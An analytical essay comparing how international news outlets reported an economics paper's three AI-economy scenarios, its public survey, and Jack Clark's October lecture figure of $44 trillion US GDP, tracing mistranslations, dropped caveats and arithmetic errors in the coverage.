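CNews also put the modest scenario under the heading "Base scenario" (*Базовый сценарий*). Central banks and finance ministries use this term for the outcome they consider most likely, but Korinek and colleagues did not present any of their three scenarios that way. In the next part of the article, CNews wrote that growth "doubles, to 5.4%", combining the web page's "twice its normal rate" with the paper's figure for the final year, which is nearly three times the normal rate.

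Lubnina opens by saying that Anthropic's economists "built a forecast" (*построили прогноз*) of the situation in 2030. Near the end she says that "for now these are rather reflections" on how events might develop. The first description is too strong and the second too weak. The scenarios rest on 44 equations, and someone who accepts the assumptions can't dismiss the results as reflections. For the substantial scenario, she also writes "twice as fast as usual, +8%" without explaining that the first figure is a growth rate and the second is the gap from an economy without AI.

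The clearest case of meaning lost between languages is at Euronews, which published its report in English and Russian under the same reporter's name. The English summary describes "an economic model projecting how AI might reshape the US economy" and mentions three scenarios, including one in which GDP grows 15 percent a year while nearly a fifth of office workers are out of a job. In literal translation, the summary of the Russian version, *Anthropic: ИИ к 2030 году может дать рост 15% и массовую безработицу* (2026), says that Anthropic "presented a forecast" of AI's effect, from weak changes to a boom "with GDP growth of 15% and loss of work for a fifth of employees".

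The Russian summary is shorter, and nearly every word it omits is a qualification. "Model" and "might" became "forecast", and the three scenarios became a range. Without "a year", the 15 percent could be read as total growth to 2030, far below the extreme scenario's 40 percent. Without "office", the job losses cover all employees, the same error as in NDTV Profit's headline. The Russian headline is still cautious, however, and says that AI "may give" (*может дать*) growth and mass unemployment.

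Bao Yilong's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic又发文：AI时代的经济会是什么样子？* ("Anthropic publishes again: what will the economy look like in the AI era?"), follows Anthropic's web page closely, from the nurse's tasks to the four findings. The summary at the top describes the substantial scenario as a major transformation in which "GDP doubles" (*GDP翻倍*), but the body correctly states that "the economy's growth rate doubles" (*经济增速翻倍*).

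If GDP doubled from its mid-2026 level, it would reach about $63 trillion, while the middle (substantial) scenario ends at $36.3 trillion and the extreme one at $44.4 trillion. In the summary, the middle scenario therefore produces a much larger economy than the extreme one. A careful reader could notice the error, since GDP growing 15 percent a year would take about four and a half years to double.

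Bao repeats Anthropic's point that the future is not settled but leaves out the statement about predictions. Near the end, Bao calls the results a "somewhat cruel forecast" (*略显残酷的预测*). The heading above the four findings uses stronger wording, "four cruel truths about 2030" (*关于2030年的四个残酷真相*).

The table compares the wording with whether each outlet reported that the scenarios are not predictions or have no probabilities. Translations are literal.

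| Outlet | Date | Wording | Disclaimer reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 9 September | "seeks to test how AI could impact" | Yes |
| Axios | 9 September | "sketches out how AI might reshape" | Not outright |
| The News International | 9 September | "predicts how AI could reshape" | No |
| Gizmodo | 9 September | "builds model to predict" | No |
| Nolan, for Fortune | 10 September | "maps three wildly different futures" | Yes |
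| Open Magazine | 10 September | "warns" | Partly ("modelled possibilities") |
| Mathrubhumi | 10 September | "projects" | No |
| CNews | 11 September | "wages will fall"; "forecast" | Yes, quoted in full |
| Tom's Guide | September | "modeled what AI could do" | Yes, twice |
| Wallstreetcn | September | "somewhat cruel forecast" | No |
| Kommersant FM | 19 October | "built a forecast" | No |

The verb in a headline is a poor guide to the rest of the article. CNews had one of the firmest headlines but the fullest disclaimer. Axios had one of the mildest headlines but never stated the disclaimer outright, though it did write "If these scenarios prove anything like reality", which partly conveys the same caution. For people who read only the headlines, CNews was therefore one of the worst reports and Axios one of the best.

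The document reporters worked from probably mattered more than their choice of words. Judging by their examples and figures, Bao, Lubnina and Mathrubhumi relied mainly on the web page, which doesn't include the disclaimer. CNews found the disclaimer in the paper and gave numbers that appear only there, such as the modest scenario's 0.5 percent fall in knowledge-work employment. Axios also used the paper's figures but didn't report the disclaimer.

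### How the survey became a second forecast

Several outlets also reported a forecast by the American public, which the public never made. For Korinek and colleagues, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August. It asked them five things:

- when AI will be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery
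- how much of the work AI can do people will actually use it for
- whether AI will do five of those tasks alone or with a worker
- how long a suitable task takes with AI compared with without it
- how many months someone displaced by AI will need to find a job in a new occupation

None of the questions was about GDP, wages or the unemployment rate. The economists turned each answer into a setting for the model. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The economists treated all eight tasks as 95 percent of knowledge work, because some of it will still have to be done in person, and knowledge work as 62 percent of all work:

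6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 ≈ 0.44

The median answers imply that AI can affect 44 percent of the economy's tasks, slightly less than in the extreme scenario. They also imply that people use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, as in the substantial scenario, and that AI automates about half of its work, as in the modest one. The economists took the settings they had not asked about, such as the supply of capital and the number of new tasks, from the substantial scenario, then ran the model to calculate GDP.

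The authors write in an appendix that respondents "were not asked to forecast the outcomes". A respondent who expects AI to do six of the eight tasks might also expect a recession, but the survey would not have recorded that.

The News International nonetheless wrote that the average respondent "forecasts a major surge in output" along with "major disruption" for workers exposed to AI. "Major disruption" is wrong even as a description of the model's results, because the median outcome is a 4.2 percent fall in knowledge-work employment and 4.6 percent unemployment. Bao wrote that most ordinary people's expectations best match the substantial scenario, with GDP 10 percent higher and unemployment around 5 percent. The median is close to that scenario, but the middle half of the implied GDP gains runs from 3 to 19 percent, so a quarter of respondents gave answers that imply gains below 3 percent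 and another quarter above 19 percent.

Tom's Guide used safer wording in a subheading: "Most Americans aren't expecting the extreme version". The respondents never saw the three scenarios, but only about a tenth of them gave answers consistent with the extreme one.

NPR and The News International both correctly reported that the survey had nearly 11,000 respondents, but the economic results come from only 3,259 of them, about three in ten. Morning Consult randomly asked respondents about either 2027 or 2030, and the economists used only the answers for 2030. They also needed a usable answer to all five questions, so they excluded anyone who was unsure about one of them. The remaining sample is still easily large enough for a median. But if the random split was even, roughly four in ten of those asked about 2030 were excluded, and people with no firm opinion about AI are probably overrepresented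 among them.

The web page's figure of 10 percent is probably the result of a different calculation, not a loose rounding of the paper's 8.6 percent. For the 8.6 percent, the economists ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people and took the median result. Putting the five median answers into the paper's equations together, as if one person had given them all, produces about 10 percent. Both are fair summaries, but there may have been no respondent who gave all five median answers.

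The survey's question about time savings weakens even the more careful statement that the public's views imply the substantial scenario. The question was about "today's AI", but the economists used the answers as the productivity gain for 2030. People who expect AI to improve quickly could not include that improvement in their answers to this question, so the implied GDP may be too low.

The other detail points the opposite way and is probably more serious. The survey also asked people with jobs to estimate how much of their own working time they spend on things AI could do roughly as well by 2030. The median knowledge worker put it at 27 percent, while the list of eight tasks gives 71 percent for the same group. If they had used the answers about people's own jobs, AI would be able to affect far fewer of the economy's tasks:

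0.27 × 0.62 ≈ 0.17

With the other median answers unchanged, the paper's equations would then put GDP roughly 4 percent above the no-AI path, and the public's forecast would fall between the modest and substantial scenarios. Korinek and colleagues report the gap and note that it is common in surveys about new technology. People may underestimate how much of their own work a machine could do, or they may know their own jobs better than they know contract law and bookkeeping. The survey can't show which explanation is right, so the public's "forecast" depends partly on which question the economists used.

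On 16 October, the same five economists published a follow-up study, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared the public's answers with those of Anthropic's staff. People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is very similar in both groups. This finding is closer to a public forecast than anything in the September paper, because it concerns what people themselves think will happen to unemployment.

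### How far Anthropic invited the reading

The best evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to read the scenarios as forecasts is on its own web page. Near the top, Anthropic invites visitors to "make your own predictions about AI capabilities" and see what economy they imply. This is accurate, because visitors make predictions about AI and the economic result is derived from them. Further down, however, Anthropic tells visitors "You predicted one possible future for the economy", although they only answered five questions about AI and job searches.

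Other wording on the page has a similar effect. The results appear as numbered "findings", a word that usually refers to facts about the world. The closing caution, "actual outcomes may differ materially", is nearly identical to the standard warning companies attach to their earnings forecasts. Given this wording, reporters who thought they had read a forecast were not being careless.

The economists also contribute to this in their conclusions, where they write that future data "will tell us which scenario we are in", as if the economy had to be in one of the three. It could easily end up between them, or in a combination that none of them covers.

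Anthropic's chief executive had also made forecasts before the paper. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in May 2025 that Dario Amodei thought AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, four months after the model stops, and the extreme scenario's unemployment rate of 11.9 percent falls inside his range. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". The quotation reads as a description of something he expected, though the "could" in Axios' report leaves room for it not to happen.

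In January 2026 Dario Amodei said that AI could bring very high GDP growth and very high unemployment at the same time, which had never happened before, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*. Eight months later his company published a model whose extreme scenario has this combination. Euronews and Open Magazine also linked him to the scenarios. Euronews tagged its report "Economic forecast" and "Dario Amodei", and Open Magazine used a photograph of him with a caption that began "Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's company projects".

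His employees tend to share his expectations about the technology. In the October study, Sacher and colleagues found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. In the extreme scenario, AI can do about 80 percent of knowledge work. The staff were answering about their own jobs, which include a lot of programming, so this doesn't mean they expect the extreme scenario for the whole economy. But their answers give some support to reporters who suspect that people at Anthropic find the scenario's assumptions about AI's abilities realistic.

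In a note on the title page, the paper's authors say they speak for themselves. That claim has some substance, since Fortune had already used McCrory's account of the labor market to argue that Amodei was wrong.

The paper also can't confirm Amodei's forecast. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in one scenario, which is within his range, but that figure depends heavily on how slowly pay adjusts. In the other two scenarios unemployment stays below 5 percent, far outside his range. The model has no category for entry-level workers, so it can't test his claim about their jobs. Readers can use it to see what his forecast would require of AI and the job market, but it gives those who doubt the forecast no reason to accept it.

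I think the reply works for the paper but not for the web page, where Anthropic writes as "we" throughout and says the model will inform the policy ideas it proposes.

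## October: Jack Clark's Bangkok speech and the $44 trillion figure

The extreme scenario's GDP figure returned to the news on 17 October, when Jack Clark used it in a speech to government and finance officials in Bangkok. The speech was the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. It was mainly about AI in science, and the GDP figure took up one paragraph. Clark (2026) published the text two days later in *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter, and noted that he had ad-libbed parts of the speech.

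### What Clark said

Clark told the audience that Anthropic had done "some of our own modeling" of how the economy might develop. He asked them to assume that AI can complete a broad range of tasks on its own and spreads quickly through the economy. Under these "singularity-esque conditions", he said, US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that this "sounds outlandish" but thought it followed from "the technology continuing to get better".

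Clark didn't name the scenario, but only the extreme one ends near $44 trillion, and his two assumptions summarize it fairly. The passage leaves out the other two scenarios, the economy without AI, and the 11.9 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario. It also doesn't mention that anyone could look up the model online.

Clark's sentence is still a scenario, with an "if" and a "could", but he weakened the "if" elsewhere in the lecture by telling the audience, "The singularity is here." By "singularity" he means a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. A listener who combines his claim that the singularity is here with the "singularity-esque conditions" gets a forecast of $44 trillion, although Clark never draws this conclusion.

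It would also be a poor inference, because Clark's evidence that the singularity has begun comes mostly from research, such as an AI model that solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The extreme scenario depends on how much ordinary knowledge work AI takes over, and in mid-2026 AI was doing 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

Clark's explanation of the figure also doesn't match the model. He used the figure to support an argument about science, saying economic doctrine suggests that if GDP grew this much, "new industries and inventions would need to have been created". But in the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra output comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply and from added capital, and almost none comes from science. Clark may be right about a real economy that grew this fast, since the model probably understates innovation.

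The $44 trillion figure comes from the extreme scenario, which requires people to adopt AI very fast as well as "the technology continuing to get better." AI also gets better in the substantial scenario, which ends $8 trillion lower. In September, Clark had told NPR that he expected AI to enter the economy more slowly than it develops. He sounded more open to fast adoption in Bangkok. In an interview with Bhatt for the IMF's magazine (*Bangkok*), held on the sidelines of the meetings, he said that "diffusion could be unusually rapid" and gave coding as a precedent.

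Another of his remarks to Bhatt is a reason to doubt the $44 trillion. He said that building AI infrastructure had already raised the prices of computers and memory, and that he expected more inflation from the equipment that AI-driven science and robotics will need. In the lecture, too, he described supply chains so strained that prices were rising. If such shortages persist, the better guide is the paper's scarce-capital version of the extreme scenario, where GDP reaches only $40.7 trillion.

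### How the wire report changed the figure

The first agency report, Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026), came out the same day. It said "one of the company's internal economic models" forecast that AI could expand US output to $44 trillion.

Clark's text contains neither "internal" nor "forecasting". "Internal" is an understandable reading of "our own modeling", but Anthropic had published the model more than five weeks earlier. The word probably misled readers more than "forecasting" did, because it suggests that outsiders have to take the number on trust, when they could have entered slower adoption in the scenario explorer and seen the $44 trillion figure fall.

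Reuters also left out both of Clark's assumptions and kept only his looser remark about the technology getting better. Clark probably stated the assumptions in the speech, because the quotations in the report follow his written text closely, apart from small changes such as "very outlandish" for "outlandish".

A few hours later, The News International published *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), whose headline ended with "Anthropic model forecasts". The article reuses the Reuters quotations and adds the incorrect claim that AI could "nearly double" US output. The line under the headline gives both figures, $30 trillion and $44 trillion, so readers could see that the increase is less than 50%. The outlet had reported on the model on 9 September, but in October it referred to "internal Anthropic economic models" as if they were new.

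Three reports on 18 October, from Thailand, China and Syria, restored some of the caution by adding that the result holds under certain conditions. The Syrian state agency SANA credited Reuters, and all three probably drew on a longer version of the Reuters story.

InfoQuest's *IMF&World Bank* (2026), from a Thai news agency, and Cailian Press's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) ("Anthropic co-founder: AI could raise US GDP by nearly 50%, but may slip out of human control") both put a new percentage in the headline. It comes from dividing the two round numbers in the speech coverage:

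44 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.47

The increase is measured from today to 2030, but the headlines credit all of it to AI. About a quarter of it has nothing to do with AI, partly because the model's economy would grow without AI and partly because "just over $30 trillion" is a low starting point (the model has about $31.7 trillion for mid-2026). AI's contribution is still 32 percent. Headlines about the extreme scenario had now used three different figures, 15, 32 and nearly 50 percent, although its results had not changed since September.

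Cailian Press at least mentioned a danger in its headline alongside the $44 trillion figure. The article reported Clark's warning that AI could be misused to make biological and cyber weapons, and that only a few years remain to build safeguards. Its readers therefore got some of what Gizmodo had missed in September, but they were not told that the model excludes these dangers, so its GDP figure assumes no such disaster happens.

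The headline of Hammoud's (2026) SANA article, *Anthropic sees AI lifting U.S. GDP to $44 trillion by 2030*, is much firmer than the text. The word "sees" presents the number as the company's expectation, while the text describes it as "a scenario generated by an Anthropic internal model, not an established economic outcome", which is more careful than anything in the first Reuters report. But Hammoud also presented Clark's comment about new industries and inventions as a condition for the growth, and the model has no such condition.

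### Four articles on one site

EconoTimes covered the subject four times in nine days. Its 18 October article, by Elias Mercer, puts the extreme scenario in both the headline and the first sentence. It gives the GDP figures for the other two scenarios, notes that they are in 2025 prices, and reports that workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent and that job prospects weaken for many knowledge workers. It does this in fewer than a hundred words, and the Reuters report is longer, so lack of space doesn't explain what the other outlets left out.

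Less than a day later, the same site published EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026), without a named reporter. It left out nearly everything Mercer had included and described the source as "one internal AI model". InfoQuest had made the same change. The model is a set of economic equations, but "AI model" usually means a system like Claude, so readers could easily think that Anthropic had asked its chatbot to predict GDP. The article also calls the result an "internal forecast" that holds "under favorable conditions", even though nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed in that scenario.

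The unsigned article adds a useful check by calculating that growing from $30 trillion to $44 trillion in four years takes about 10 percent growth a year. This agrees with the extreme scenario's average, but only because two errors cancel out. The article starts from too low a figure and allows half a year too many.

Mercer wrote about the lecture again that evening in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026). He worked from Clark's published text and checked its test scores, noting, for example, that the model that scored 67.7 percent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam had used tools. He did not mention the $44 trillion figure.

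The table follows the figure through the reports that used it, in order of publication.

| Date | Report | Name for the model or result | Conditions on the $44 trillion | Other two scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Clark's text | "Our own modeling" | AI does many tasks alone and spreads quickly | Only as "different versions of the economy" |
| 17 October | Reuters | "Internal economic models forecasting" | Technology keeps improving | No |
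| 17 October | The News International | "Model forecasts" | Technology keeps improving | No |
| 18 October | Cailian Press | "Internal model predicts" (translated) | "Specific conditions" (translated); technology keeps improving | No |
| 18 October | Hammoud | "Projects"; "a scenario" | "Certain conditions"; AI improves and new industries emerge | No |
| 18 October | EconoTimes (Mercer) | "Most extreme AI scenario" | Rapid advances and adoption | Yes, with GDP figures |
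| 19 October | EconoTimes (unsigned) | "Internal AI model projecting" | "Favorable conditions" | No |
| 26 October | EconoTimes (Mercer) | Clark "argued" | "Singularity-like conditions" | No |

Only one of the seven news reports mentioned the assumption of quick adoption, which Clark himself had doubted in September. None mentioned the no-AI path or the model's unemployment rates. Cailian Press and the unsigned EconoTimes article reported Clark's acknowledgment that AI is already eliminating call center and customer service jobs. But that remark is about the present, and a reader would not guess from it that the $44 trillion economy has about 14 million fewer jobs than it would have without AI.

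Clark was responsible for most of the omissions. His paragraph left out the scenario's name, the other results, the no-AI path and the unemployment. A clause such as "in the most extreme of our three scenarios" would have fixed the worst of this. He leads the institute that published the paper, so he must have known about the other scenarios. But his choice fits the lecture's stated subject, the benefits of AI, and an audience of economists would have noticed the "if you assume".

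The reporters were responsible for the words "internal", "forecast", "AI model" and "nearly double", and for omitting the assumption about adoption. A wire reporter filing from a conference has some excuse, but the outlets that rewrote the story a day later had time to look for the model, as Mercer did.

Cailian Press and the unsigned EconoTimes article gave readers a reason to be wary of Clark by noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in November. EconoTimes wrote that the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, while Cailian Press reported that expectations had already dropped to around $1.5 trillion.

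### What outside forecasters expected

On 26 October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) cited, alongside Clark's figure, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future. In each group surveyed, about 80 percent thought the end of 2030 would look much like 2026. Mercer rightly noted that the survey didn't ask about GDP, but he didn't identify the groups or say when they answered. The institute usually compares AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, so he probably meant these groups.

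The finding is evidence against the extreme scenario as a forecast. An economy with 15 percent growth and 12 percent unemployment would not look much like 2026, and the people surveyed were thinking of a date eleven months after the model stops, which gives AI more time to have an effect. But the finding doesn't help distinguish between the other two scenarios. Unemployment is 4.6 percent in the substantial scenario, and many people in that economy might well say that the world looked much the same.

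The 80 percent figure also doesn't give a probability for the extreme scenario. Someone who expects a familiar 2030 may still think there is a one in ten chance of upheaval. The survey doesn't contradict Clark's sentence either, because he described what could follow if AI became very capable and spread quickly. A forecaster can agree with him and still think AI won't spread quickly.

Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) also collected predictions about AI's economic effects from 560 people. They were 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records, and 401 members of the general public. This is probably the "separate analysis" that Mercer cites to explain why growth could stay modest while AI improves. The economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers,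 which took decades to show up in productivity statistics. The institute's analysts also cited shortages of energy and chips and the pace of data center construction.

Most of these are reasons to expect slow adoption even if AI is very capable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Clark's hosts had made a similar point about adoption. According to Mercer's article of 19 October, an IMF staff note from April ties AI's economic effects to how widely people adopt it.

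The forecasters may still be too cautious about the technology. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A year later, Clark listed one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, among the problems for which AI had helped to propose solutions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI's progress on three earlier benchmarks.

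Those misses concern what AI can do, so they are weak evidence about how fast companies will adopt it, which matters just as much in the extreme scenario.
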